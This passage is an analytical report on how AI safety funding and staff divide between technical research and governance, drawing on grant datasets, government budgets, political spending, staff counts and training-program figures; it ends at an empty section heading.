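The dataset posted in 2026 lists 323 events in the field's history, including the 79 grants that make up the $763.6 million. These average $9.7 million because many aren't individual grants. SFF's $144.0 million, for example, is the sum of its yearly totals from 2020 to 2025. Some of those totals differ from the chart on SFF's homepage, as reported by Manifund. The dataset has $42.3 million for 2023 and $24.0 million for 2024, while the chart has $33 million and $41 million. Different dates for the same funding round could explain part of the gap, but the two-year sums still differ by about $8 million.

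The dataset is missing many grants. It lists only $1.04 million for interpretability, while the 2023 overview includes a single grant of $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy to the research group EleutherAI. The dataset's compiler concluded that scientific attention to interpretability was 37 times ahead of its funding. Much of that gap probably comes from missing grants, and from general support and company budgets that no one has labeled as interpretability.

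The categories also make it hard to separate technical research from governance. The compiler sorted $680.0 million of the grants into research directions, then grouped the directions into families, one of which combines governance with fieldbuilding. Fieldbuilding alone received $326.1 million, or 48 percent of the sorted money, so treating the whole family as governance would overstate governance's share. Recipients' names appear only in free-text descriptions, so re-sorting the grants by organization would take a lot of work.

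Trace is much larger because its makers collected individual grants automatically. In August 2026 it covered more than 700 funders and 1,800 recipients, according to *Announcing Trace*. The average grant it lists is about $620,000. One of its sources is the Donations List Website, an older volunteer project whose creator cautions that the data is preliminary and not fully checked. Manifund adds its own best guesses for funders that don't report donations.

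Of the three, Trace is the best starting point for separating technical research from governance, because it lists individual recipients and anyone compiling the figures can replace its tags. But it is a poor source for government spending.

### The governance series and its missing think tank

The 2026 dataset includes a yearly series for governance funding, which its compiler says rose 46-fold in five years. The table shows this series alongside Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, the Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy helped found.

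| Year | Governance series | New commitments to CSET |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.4 million | – |
| 2019 | – | $55 million |
| 2020 | $1.5 million | – |
| 2021 | $3.6 million | $46.9 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 million | – |
| 2023 | $18.4 million | – |

For 2023 the dataset also has $24.6 million for technical safety, which is 57 percent of the combined technical and governance total. This is probably the split for Open Philanthropy alone, not for the whole field. The dataset's yearly donor totals for 2015 to 2023 come from a donations aggregator, and Open Philanthropy is the main funder with such totals. The two 2023 figures add up to $43.0 million, close to the $46 million that the overview attributes to Open Philanthropy. If the series covered many funders, it would also have to include SFF's roughly $30 million for that year, and the total is too small for that.

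The series is far from complete, even for one funder. Open Philanthropy recommended $38.9 million over three years for CSET in August 2021, under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures lists another $8 million, from January of that year, under the same heading. Together these grants are 13 times the series' governance figure for 2021. An article on CSET's website puts the larger grant at $42 million and CSET's total funding at over $100 million, which is about three times the sum of all five years in the series.

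CSET's grants may have been classified under national security, since much of its work concerns emerging technology in general. That would be defensible, but with CSET included, new governance commitments fell from about $50 million in 2021 to $18.4 million in 2023 instead of growing fivefold.

Spread over their terms, the 2019 grant and the larger 2021 grant gave CSET about $24 million in 2023. Adding this to the series raises governance to $42 million, moving it from behind technical safety, at $24.6 million, to well ahead. The comparison is somewhat unfair to technical work, because its multi-year grants from earlier years have not been spread the same way.

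The technical figure is uncertain too. Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* gives a total of $43.4 million. Using that figure with the $18.4 million for governance raises the technical share from 57 to 70 percent, although the two compilers drew the line between technical and governance work differently, and some grants may be counted in both figures.

With totals this small, reclassifying one grant can change the split considerably. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI $6.9 million in April 2023. If the $24.6 million technical total includes that grant, moving it to governance lowers the technical share to 41 percent. If the $18.4 million governance total includes it, moving it to technical research raises that share to 73 percent.

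Open Philanthropy defines governance more broadly than the definition used for the series. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists every grant made at least partly in the hope of influencing AI governance. It mentions scholarships and career advice as well as CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington policy institute. A total based on that list would be higher than the series, but it would include the full amount of grants that had governance as only one of several aims.

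### Government budgets

Government programs account for $339 million of the 2026 dataset. The compiler converted each stated budget into dollars at a fixed exchange rate.

| Program | Stated budget | In dollars | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce that became UK AISI | £100 million | $125 million | Testing models, research, advice to government |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | £27 million | $34 million | Technical research |
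| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $74 million | Technical research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over 5 years | $36.5 million | Research and testing |
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million over 2 years | $20 million | Technical research |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over 4 years | $19.7 million | Testing and advice |
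| American safety institute | $10 million | $10 million | Testing and standards |
| DARPA, robustness program | $10 million for one year | $10 million | Technical research |
| EU AI Office | €9.1 million | $9.8 million | Evaluations |

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, funds Safeguarded AI, a program that aims to give mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. Researchers model the setting in which the system will work, define what counts as safe there, and look for a proof that the system's actions stay within those limits. Any classification based on the work itself would count this as technical research, along with the American research programs. One of those, at the US military's research agency, DARPA, studied defenses against inputs designed to fool a model.

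The four programs that pay for technical research total $138 million, or 41 percent of the government money. The other 59 percent pays for institutes and offices that governments created to inform policy but often staffed with engineers. When the British government announced the taskforce in April 2023, the overview's author described its work as communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation, which would put all £100 million under governance. But much of the taskforce's later work was hiring researchers to test models.

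That budget is so large that the 2023 split depends on how it is classified. Counting it as governance lowers the technical share in the dataset from 57 to 15 percent, while counting it as technical work raises the share to 89 percent. McAleese's lists put two-thirds of UK AISI's staff on the technical side, and dividing the £100 million in the same proportion gives a technical share of 64 percent. This estimate assumes that engineers and policy staff cost the same, and it applies a 2025 staff list to a 2023 budget.

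The budgets also differ from annual spending. The Canadian money comes to about $7.3 million a year and the Australian money to $4.9 million. The British entry instead covers too little, because the founding £100 million would last only two years at UK AISI's current budget, which the compiler puts at about £50 million a year. The EU figure matches a 2025 European Commission tender for outside technical help with AI safety. If that is its source, the figure leaves out the salaries of the AI Office's own staff.

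Philanthropy was probably still a larger source of funding than government in 2025, although the dataset's compiler concluded that government money overtook it around 2023. The dataset's own numbers support the compiler's conclusion, since its non-government grants from 2022 onward total about $238 million, but it contains few of Coefficient Giving's grants from 2024 and 2025. Coefficient Giving says it committed $519 million over those two years to technical work, security and fieldbuilding, which is more than all of the government programs in the table combined. Several of the government budgets are also spread over four or five years.

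Some of the money counted as government funding comes from private sources. The $34 million for the Alignment Project includes unpublished amounts from philanthropic funders and companies, and Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million.

UK AISI also makes smaller grants, mostly for technical research. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. Researchers at universities and nonprofits can apply, and the institute says their results could inform both its tests of real models and its policy advice. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, so payments lag behind awards. An earlier program funded 20 projects on how AI failures could spread through systems such as finance, healthcare and energy. Those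 projects are harder to classify as technical or governance work because the program also covered social and economic effects, and the institute wanted researchers to work with policymakers.

New American funding is also weighted toward technical research. AI Forge, a joint program of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university research on interpretability, robustness and control of AI systems. Manifund reports awards of about $1.5 million over one year. AI Forge works with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has the same initials as the Canadian institute, so software that matches funders by abbreviation could merge the two.

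Adding government money therefore makes the field look more technical if the compiler sorts spending by method. Ministries and regulators also pay staff to write and enforce AI rules, which is governance spending. None of the three totals includes these salaries because they are part of much larger departmental budgets.

### Equity investment

Investors have put about $268 million into five companies that the 2026 dataset's compiler counts as safety startups:

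| Company | Investment | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $108.5 million | Security for AI systems |
| HiddenLayer | $50 million | Security for AI systems |
| Goodfire | $50 million | Interpretability |
| Gray Swan AI | $40 million | Security and testing of models |
| Lakera | $20 million | Security for AI applications |

The compiler kept this investment money separate from the grants because investors expect a return. Protect AI's investors got a return when Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, bought the startup for $634.5 million. Grant funders get no share in what the recipient builds.

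All five businesses are technical. If the compiler had included their $268 million, technical work would have gained more than the total value of most funders' grants, and governance would have gained nothing. Yet much of this money pays for sales staff and ordinary product development. Many of the security companies' customers want to stop employees from leaking data to a chatbot or strangers from tricking it. These problems are only loosely connected to severe risks from advanced AI. Goodfire is closer to the field's usual concerns, and its single $50 million round is almost 50 times the dataset's total for interpretability grants.

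Including equity would also make it unclear how much of each company's investment to count. Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion when the 2023 overview was written, and some of it paid for safety research. No one would count the full amount as AI safety funding, but it is hard to justify counting all of Goodfire's investment and none of Anthropic's. Estimating the cost of safety teams, as the overview does, avoids this problem because it counts what a company spends on safety work, regardless of where the money came from.

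Some philanthropic organizations now make both grants and investments. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organizations, offers nonprofits up to $3 million in grants and companies up to $5 million in investment, and sometimes much more. Organizations it supported have raised $500 million in later funding, according to figures that Manifund repeats. That sum should not be added to other funders' grants, because it came from those funders and from investors.

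### Governance money that grant lists miss

Some governance grants come from large general foundations that few people associate with AI safety. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from several countries. The foundation put one grant under "Special Initiatives" and the other under a program on democracy and rights, so a search of its AI programs would find neither. The 2026 dataset does not list the foundation as a funder.

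An organization may also spend its own money on advocacy instead of giving grants. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665 million in 2021. The 2023 overview left this donation out of its chart because it was so large. The institute's published grants do not include its spending on campaigns and policy staff.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a network of US super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts to influence elections as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The network's main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national policy on AI and opposes many of the rules that states have proposed. In January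 2026, it said it had raised $125 million in 2025. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta had set up its own committees and planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group's organizers hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million. These figures date from before most of the 2026 campaign, so the totals for the November elections will be higher.

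Less money goes to lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million. These figures cover everything a company lobbies on. Meta's includes privacy and children's use of social media, and even Anthropic's includes chip exports and government contracts.

Most of this money should stay out of an AI safety total. Leading the Future tries to influence AI laws, so its work would count as governance under a purely method-based rule, but its purpose is not to reduce severe risks. Anthropic's gift has a stronger case for inclusion. It alone exceeds the $18.4 million that the 2026 dataset records for governance in all of 2023. Because the gift comes from a company with a commercial interest in AI regulation, it belongs on a separate line from philanthropic grants.

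Public First Action is a social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, so it can lobby without limit and take part in elections as long as politics is not its main activity. It generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. It must file annual tax returns, but its 2026 return may not appear until late 2027. Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4) group, the report may not show who gave that group the money.

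Grant lists include some funding for 501(c)(4) groups, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which appears in SFF's 2025 recommendations. A donor who gives to such a group outside a published grant process may leave no public record.

### What US law lets foundations pay for

Under US law, ordinary charities, including most research labs and think tanks, fall under section 501(c)(3), which makes donations to them tax-deductible. They can do a limited amount of lobbying but can't support or oppose candidates. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person or family, fall under the same section but face stricter rules. Donations to 501(c)(4) groups are not deductible as charitable gifts.

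A private foundation that pays for lobbying owes a tax of 20 percent of the amount, and can owe another 100 percent if it doesn't then correct the payment. In practice, these taxes amount to a ban. The law makes exceptions for nonpartisan analysis and for technical advice that a legislative committee or government body has requested in writing. A foundation can therefore pay for a report on the merits of a licensing bill, but not for a campaign that asks voters to call their senators about it.

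The foundation can still support a charity that lobbies. It can make a general support grant, provided it does not earmark any of the money for lobbying, or it can fund a project up to the part of the budget that is not for lobbying. If a think tank plans a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000.

The charity also has its own lobbying limit. Many charities choose a formula that lets them spend 20 percent of their first $500,000 in spending on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, with total lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A charity that spends $10 million a year could use $650,000 for lobbying. No more than a quarter of that, $162,500, could go to urging the public to contact legislators. Advising a regulator on a rule generally doesn't count toward these limits, because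 it doesn't concern legislation. Most governance research doesn't count either, for the same reason.

The restrictions mainly affect people trying to pass or block a particular law. A foundation can fund every stage of an interpretability project, from salaries to computing time. It can also fund the research behind an AI bill, but the money to lobby for the bill has to come from a charity's limited lobbying allowance or from donors who give to a 501(c)(4) and forgo the tax deduction. Those donors are the least likely to appear in Trace or a foundation's grant database, so published grants probably understate governance funding even when every foundation reports in full.

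## Counting the people

Stephen McAleese's two counts of AI safety staff suggest that governance has nearly caught up with technical research. In September 2022 he estimated that about 300 FTEs did technical work and 100 did non-technical work, which covers governance, policy, advocacy and work on the field itself. In September 2025 he estimated 600 and 500. The ratio of technical to non-technical staff fell from 3:1 to 1.2:1, partly because of a real shift and partly because the two lists differ.

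### The estimates for 2022

McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, listed the organizations he knew of, estimated how many full-time researchers each had, and added them up. Two people working half-time counted as one. He preferred to use an organization's own staff page. If he couldn't, he asked people who worked there, counted people who had written safety publications, or looked at LinkedIn. The totals were 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100. The unrounded ratio is 3.2 to 1.

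The largest entry on the technical list was 80 people who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and worked at none of the listed organizations. McAleese looked up each author by hand after a commenter pointed out that his first total counted many people twice, once as forum authors and once as employees. The 80 included independent researchers, graduate students and participants in training programs. The equivalent entry on the non-technical list was 10 people. He based it on Google Scholar, where about eight of the roughly 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance" worked at none of the listed organizations.

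Some readers thought the non-technical figure was too high. One argued for about 55, because the think tank CSET, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and several others employed few people who focused on severe risks. In response, McAleese cut his count for the Leverhulme Centre from 10 to 4 and removed two organizations that had no full-time researchers, but kept CSET at 10. If the commenter was right, the 2022 ratio of technical to non-technical staff was about 5:1.

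*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives ranges of 99 to 558 for technical researchers and 41 to 203 for non-technical ones. McAleese got the ends of each range by adding up the lowest plausible figures for every entry, and then the highest. The ranges are probably too wide, because the entries are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. They also don't account for organizations he didn't know about.

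*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) explains why the charity 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 FTEs to 400 in December 2022, with a new 90 percent range of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of the 400 did technical research, compared with two-thirds in the earlier estimate, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. Hilton estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles, but the range was 2 to 2,357.

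The 400 is an average of three estimates made in different ways. The last row of the table is calculated from the other three.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs | Governance FTEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organizations in the field | 196 | 151 | 1.3:1 |
| An older estimate by Gavin Leech that included academics | 580 | 100 | 5.8:1 |
| McAleese's 2022 lists, slightly re-sorted | 267 | 81 | 3.3:1 |
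| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 2.9:1 |

The charity's result of roughly 3:1 is only partly independent of McAleese's, because his lists are one of its three inputs. The other two inputs differ widely. Including academics makes the field look far more technical, while the AI Watch database gave 1.3:1 in 2022, almost the same ratio that McAleese found in 2025. If the database's figure is used as the baseline, the ratio has hardly changed since 2022. Hilton warned that the database might omit some organizations' staff, count some people twice or include people who had left, so it isn't a better baseline than McAleese's lists, but its much lower figure does show that the 3:1 starting point was never firmly established.

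### How McAleese made the 2025 lists

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese found organizations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He then visited each organization's website and estimated the number of staff himself. For non-technical organizations, he also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. He gave no ranges this time, and he explained the method only after a commenter asked about it.

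The post's text and tables differ slightly. The text gives 49 non-technical organizations with 500 FTEs, but the table has 45 with 489. The technical rows add up to 629 FTEs, matching the text, but the total at the foot of the table is 645, which is left over from the first edition, where Apart Research was listed twice. Three of the technical groups have closed, and without them the total is 604. None of these discrepancies changes the technical share by more than about one percentage point.

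The most serious criticism came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a technical research center in Berkeley. He argued that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organizations rather than the people who work on AI safety. Many academics do safety research more or less full-time without using the label or belonging to such an organization. Some employees of the listed organizations work on other things, but the researcher expected the missing people to outnumber them. McAleese agreed that he was using organizations' staff as a proxy for the field, and said he might add an "other" category. His 2022 list had one with 80 people, but the 2025 list has no equivalent apart from a couple of researchers listed by name.

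The same researcher put CHAI's technical staff at 18 FTEs, not 10. McAleese had given it 25 in 2022, so his two lists show a 60 percent decline, but the real one was probably much smaller, if there was one. The researcher also said that the technical list left out many Chinese groups, including some that call their work AI safety. That list has one research group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, while the non-technical list has at least four Chinese organizations with 35 FTEs between them, so the missing Chinese staff are probably mainly technical. McAleese asked readers to tell him about organizations he had missed.

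A Leverhulme Centre employee thought only about a quarter of the centre's 25 FTEs were relevant. McAleese told the employee he could lower the figure, but the table still lists 25. He had settled on 4 three years earlier, after similar criticism. The employee also named the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society, as a likely overcount.

Company figures are doubtful too. McAleese based them largely on published research agendas and papers, and a commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 on the list. McAleese also tried to include only teams that work on safety full-time, so the figures leave out staff who spend part of their time on it. McAleese acknowledged that there could be a lot of them.

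Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising. His 2022 estimate for 2016 was under 50 technical researchers, but his 2025 data puts the number for that year at over 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering groups that had already existed for years, his current technical figure could be too low by 50 to 100 percent. But part of the revision comes from a change in method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organization had grown steadily since it was founded, whereas for the new charts he assumed that it had always had as many staff as it has now.

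That assumption also makes McAleese's growth rates unreliable. His charts show technical staff growing by 21 percent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 percent. But they count 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI from 2018 onward, although his own estimate for 2022 was 10. The rates therefore reflect when organizations were founded much more than how fast they hired. His headline totals for 2022 and 2025 imply annual growth of 26 percent for technical staff and 71 percent for non-technical staff.

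### Figures published since

80,000 Hours no longer estimates how the field divides between technical research and governance. In 2025, it replaced the article containing its old estimate with a new profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Qureshi, 2025, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*). The new profile compares about 300 people in 2022 with McAleese's figure of 1,100 in 2025. It uses 80,000 Hours' original figure for 2022 instead of the revised 400, which makes the growth look larger.

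80,000 Hours thinks McAleese's total is probably too low, and estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. It repeats that estimate in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* (2026), explaining that McAleese included only organizations that explicitly describe themselves as working on AI safety. This is truer of his technical list than of his non-technical one, which includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, CSET and other organizations with much broader interests. The undercount is therefore probably larger for technical work.

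An estimate of a few thousand people leaves the split between technical and governance work very uncertain. Even if the total is only 2,000, about 900 people are missing from McAleese's lists. The technical share would be 30 percent if all of them do governance work and 76 percent if they all do technical work.

Nobody appears to have published a full count of the field in 2026. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. That is 3.4 percent of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

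McAleese's technical list has only 85 FTEs at the same companies, and none at xAI. Most of the difference is at OpenAI, where Olson counted about 200 people and McAleese 15. Hiring since McAleese's count is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Olson may have included people who prevent everyday misuse of the companies' products, whom McAleese would leave out. Mentat complains that Olson's column doesn't define safety work, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the number of people working on severe risks.

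McAleese's lists have also become outdated since September 2025. For example, he lists 15 FTEs at Coefficient Giving, while Manifund counted 43 AI grantmaking staff there in 2026.

### Has governance really caught up?

Of the 489 FTEs on the 2025 non-technical list, 294 are at organizations founded by 2022. McAleese estimated that all non-technical work in 2022 amounted to 86 FTEs before rounding. Either these organizations have more than tripled in size or he missed many of them the first time.

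Non-technical staff rose by 403 FTEs between the two counts, partly because the field grew and partly because the later list is wider. Organizations founded after 2022 account for 195 of these FTEs, and growth at the 12 organizations on both lists accounts for 90. The remaining 118 come from 13 organizations that existed in 2022 but were not on that year's non-technical list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society. (These 13 have 128 FTEs, minus the 10 FTEs listed as "other" in 2022.) The wider list therefore accounts for at most 29 percent of the rise, and probably less, because some of those 13 organizations must have hired people after 2022.

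Technical staff need the same check, since the 2025 technical list is also wider. The table compares the ratios in three ways.

| Comparison | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's totals before rounding | 277 to 86 (3.2:1) | 604 to 489 (1.2:1) |
| Only organizations named on the 2022 lists | 197 to 76 (2.6:1) | 223 to 166 (1.3:1) |
| The 2025 lists, with 2025 staff numbers used for both years | 386 to 294 (1.3:1) | 604 to 489 (1.2:1) |

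Comparing the same organizations over time is the most informative approach, because adding organizations to the list cannot affect the result. Their technical staff grew by only 13 percent, partly because three groups closed, while their non-technical staff more than doubled. Some of that contrast comes from the disputed 2025 entries for CHAI and the Leverhulme Centre. Changing these to 18 and 6 raises the ratio of technical to non-technical staff from 1.3:1 to 1.6:1. That is still well below the earlier 2.6:1, so the shift toward governance remains after these corrections.

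Applying 2025 staff numbers to both years almost eliminates the change. This sets an upper limit on how much of the change a wider list could explain, but it isn't realistic for 2022 because it assumes that no organization founded by then has grown or shrunk since.

A more plausible baseline assumes that the organizations McAleese missed in 2022 later grew at the same rate as the ones he counted. Non-technical organizations on both lists had 46 percent of their 2025 staff in 2022, and technical groups on both lists that were still open had 75 percent. Scaling the missed organizations' 2025 staff to those percentages and adding the results to his count gives 304 technical and 135 non-technical FTEs in 2022, or 2.3:1. Adding all 90 people in the two "other" entries raises the ratio to 2.6:1. Some of them were probably students or staff at the missed organizations, so the actual ratio may be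 between these two figures.

On this baseline, the technical share fell to 55 percent from about 70 percent, not from 76 percent. The shift toward governance was still large, but smaller than in the headline figures. Google Scholar offers some independent support, with more than 300 researchers using the "AI governance" label in 2025, compared with 45 in 2022. But anyone can choose that label, including people who study copyright or discrimination, so the count doesn't show how many work on severe risks.

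The 2025 figures understate the technical share because they lack an "other" category. Independent researchers and unaffiliated students made up 29 percent of the technical total in 2022. If 80 such people were still working in 2025 and none was on a listed team, the ratio of technical to governance staff that year would have been 1.4:1.

### A recount

The errors in the 2025 lists affect both the technical and governance counts, so the recount below corrects them together. It starts from McAleese's tables and leaves out government bodies, to cover only the part of the field that philanthropy and companies fund.

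| Step | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's tables | 604 | 489 | 55% |
| Remove government bodies | 553 | 404 | 58% |
| Correct CHAI and the Leverhulme Centre | 561 | 385 | 59% |
| Add seven American policy groups | 561 | 441 | 56% |
| Add policy staff at Anthropic and Meta | 561 | 461 | 55% |

The government bodies are UK AISI, the European AI Office, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and ARIA, which has one FTE on the technical list. Together they have 51 technical and 85 non-technical FTEs. Removing them raises the technical share because McAleese counted the whole European office as non-technical.

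The numbers added to McAleese's count are guesses. His list omits the RAND Technology and Security Policy Center, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress, the Institute for Law & AI, SeedAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. No reliable figures are available for how many of their staff work on severe AI risks, so the table gives each group 8 FTEs, the median for his non-technical list. Several of these groups also work on other subjects, so their total staff, even if known, would be too high a count. McAleese's technical list includes safety researchers at Anthropic and Meta, but his non-technical list includes no policy staff at either company. The table gives each of them 10 policy staff, the number he used for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

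All these changes bring the technical share back to 55 percent, partly by luck, because different guesses would change the result. If the seven policy groups have 15 relevant people each and the two companies 20 each, the share is 51 percent. It is 59 percent if all nine have only 5 each and the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and CSET are counted at a quarter of their listed staff, as the Leverhulme Centre was. Across these cases, the total outside government ranges from about 950 to 1,090 FTEs, or 1,090 to 1,230 with the government bodies included.

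The range of 51 to 59 percent is based on McAleese's count of company researchers and on classifying evaluators as technical. Moving METR and Apollo to governance would make the two sides equal in the recount, at 511 FTEs each. Replacing his 85 company researchers with Olson's 373 would raise the technical share to 65 percent. That is probably too high, because some of the people she counted may do policy work or work on risks that McAleese left out.

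Academics and Chinese researchers are harder to add to the recount because nobody has estimated how many are missing. Adding 100 technical researchers would raise the technical share by about four percentage points, and adding 100 governance researchers would lower it by about five. The complaints about McAleese's lists suggest that more of the missing people do technical work, so the technical share is probably above 55 percent, as long as evaluators count as technical.

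## Training programs and job openings

Training programs show where newcomers are heading, which a headcount of current staff cannot. MATS, one of the largest research training programs, is still overwhelmingly technical. Governance has its own fellowships, but the figures here cover too few of them to show whether they offset MATS's technical focus.

### Places on each track

MATS pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks, usually full time. MATS reports that it had 63 participants and 20 mentors in its winter 2023–24 cohort, and 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort. In autumn 2026 it began moving to three cohorts a year, so it can offer more places each year even if cohorts stay the same size.

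A dash in the table marks a figure not found here, which the program may still have published.

| Program | Kind of work | Known cohort sizes | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Mainly technical | 63 in winter 2023–24; 120 in summer 2026 | About 10% |
| SPAR | Part-time research training | Over 500 expected in the latest 2026 round | – |
| GovAI fellowships | Governance | – | All |
| Horizon fellowship | Governance, in the US government | – | All |
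| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Governance | 29 in 2025 | All |
| ERA | Technical and governance | – | – |
| BlueDot Impact | Courses | – | – |

The IAPS figure comes from Longterm Wiki (2026), whose automated check found 29 names on the institute's list of 2025 fellows. The entry also reports more than 5,600 applicants, which the check could not confirm. ERA lists its fellows by track in *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and does the same for the summer, so someone could count the fellows in each track by hand.

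Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, broke down the current program in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around the start of 2026. He put it at 27 percent evaluations, 26 percent interpretability, 18 percent oversight and control, 12 percent research on agents, 10 percent governance and 9 percent security. Governance's share had stayed about the same for two years. Counting evaluations as governance raises the governance share to 37 percent, so technical research has the larger share either way.

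The interviewer had asked about mentors, so the percentages may not describe fellows. The percentages for mentors and fellows can differ because some mentors take many more fellows than others. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has worked with about 60 fellows over the years.

Kidd gave several reasons for the low governance share. MATS is based mainly in Berkeley, a technical hub, and he thinks larger governance programs already exist elsewhere. The committee of 20 to 40 researchers and organization leaders that rates prospective mentors has also tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, even though many of its members work in governance. Kidd thinks good governance research is harder to do because it is less clear which projects would lead to action. Two years earlier, in a 2024 discussion, MATS had said that a shortage of suitable mentors,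 not money, limited the governance part of its program.

Most of these reasons concern MATS's specialty, so its 10 percent governance share is poor evidence about the field. If that share applies to fellows, the summer 2026 cohort had about 12 people in governance and 108 in technical work, including evaluations. IAPS alone had 29 fellows in 2025, more than twice as many as those 12. Governance programs would need to offer 96 places, or just over three cohorts the size of IAPS's, to close the gap in that one MATS cohort. GovAI and Horizon might supply many of those places, and the split of SPAR's 500 places could matter more than all of these programs.

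MATS offers its winter 2027 cohort a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and $8,000 on the others. A technical fellow can therefore cost 56 percent more in stipend and computing than a fellow on another track, so equal numbers of places would not mean equal spending.

### Who applies and who gets in

An unsigned analysis of MATS's summer 2026 applications, hosted outside the program's own site, gives more detail on technical research and governance. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. Applicants first selected the tracks that interested them. After a central screening, the remaining applicants applied to particular mentors, who ranked the candidates they wanted. Percentages in the table are shares of the previous column.

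| Track ticked | Applied | Reached mentors | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 (38%) | 147 (23%) | 107 (73%) |
| Theory | 687 | 229 (33%) | 75 (33%) | 36 (48%) |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 (45%) | 30 (15%) | 17 (57%) |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 (42%) | 25 (16%) | 20 (80%) |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 69 (25%) | 14 (20%) | 6 (43%) |

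Applicants who selected a governance track passed the central screening more often than those who selected the empirical track, but mentors ranked a smaller share of them. This could be because there were too few governance mentors, or because many governance applicants had strong applications but did not suit the projects on offer.

The rows overlap because applicants could tick as many tracks as they liked. Someone who ticked both empirical research and policy, then received an interpretability place, counts as an offer in both rows, so the last column adds up to 186 even though MATS made only 126 offers. Between 20 and 37 percent of applicants, and between 16 and 29 percent of those with offers, ticked at least one of the two governance tracks. The low figures assume that everyone who ticked the less popular governance track also ticked the other, and the high figures assume that nobody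 ticked both. At most 19 offers, or 15 percent, went to people who had not ticked the empirical track, so few successful applicants can have wanted only governance.

Counting applications would therefore make governance look at least twice as large a part of MATS as Kidd's 10 percent figure does.

### Applicants, places and jobs

Applications measure interest, places measure how many people mentors and funders can support, and jobs measure whom employers will pay. SPAR's parent organization, Kairos (2026), reports 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. It has also identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs.

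These figures imply one place for every 12 applicants, but they can't be used to calculate the share of trainees who get jobs. The 80 jobs are a cumulative total for all of Kairos's programs, including its support for university groups, while the 500 places belong to one round that had yet to fill them, so dividing the two to get a 16 percent job rate would be wrong. Kairos also calls the 80 a conservative estimate. It used an AI agent to search for former participants, checked the results by hand and applied a fairly strict test of which employers counted. Measuring the job rate would require following one SPAR round for a year or two and counting how many of its members found work.

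The three measures can also grow at different speeds. SPAR's applications rose 150 percent in six months, but Kairos found that many more of them were low quality and that the number of strong ones grew more slowly. One person may apply to several programs, so adding up applications across programs would overstate the number of newcomers. None of the SPAR figures separates technical from governance work.

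### Where participants went

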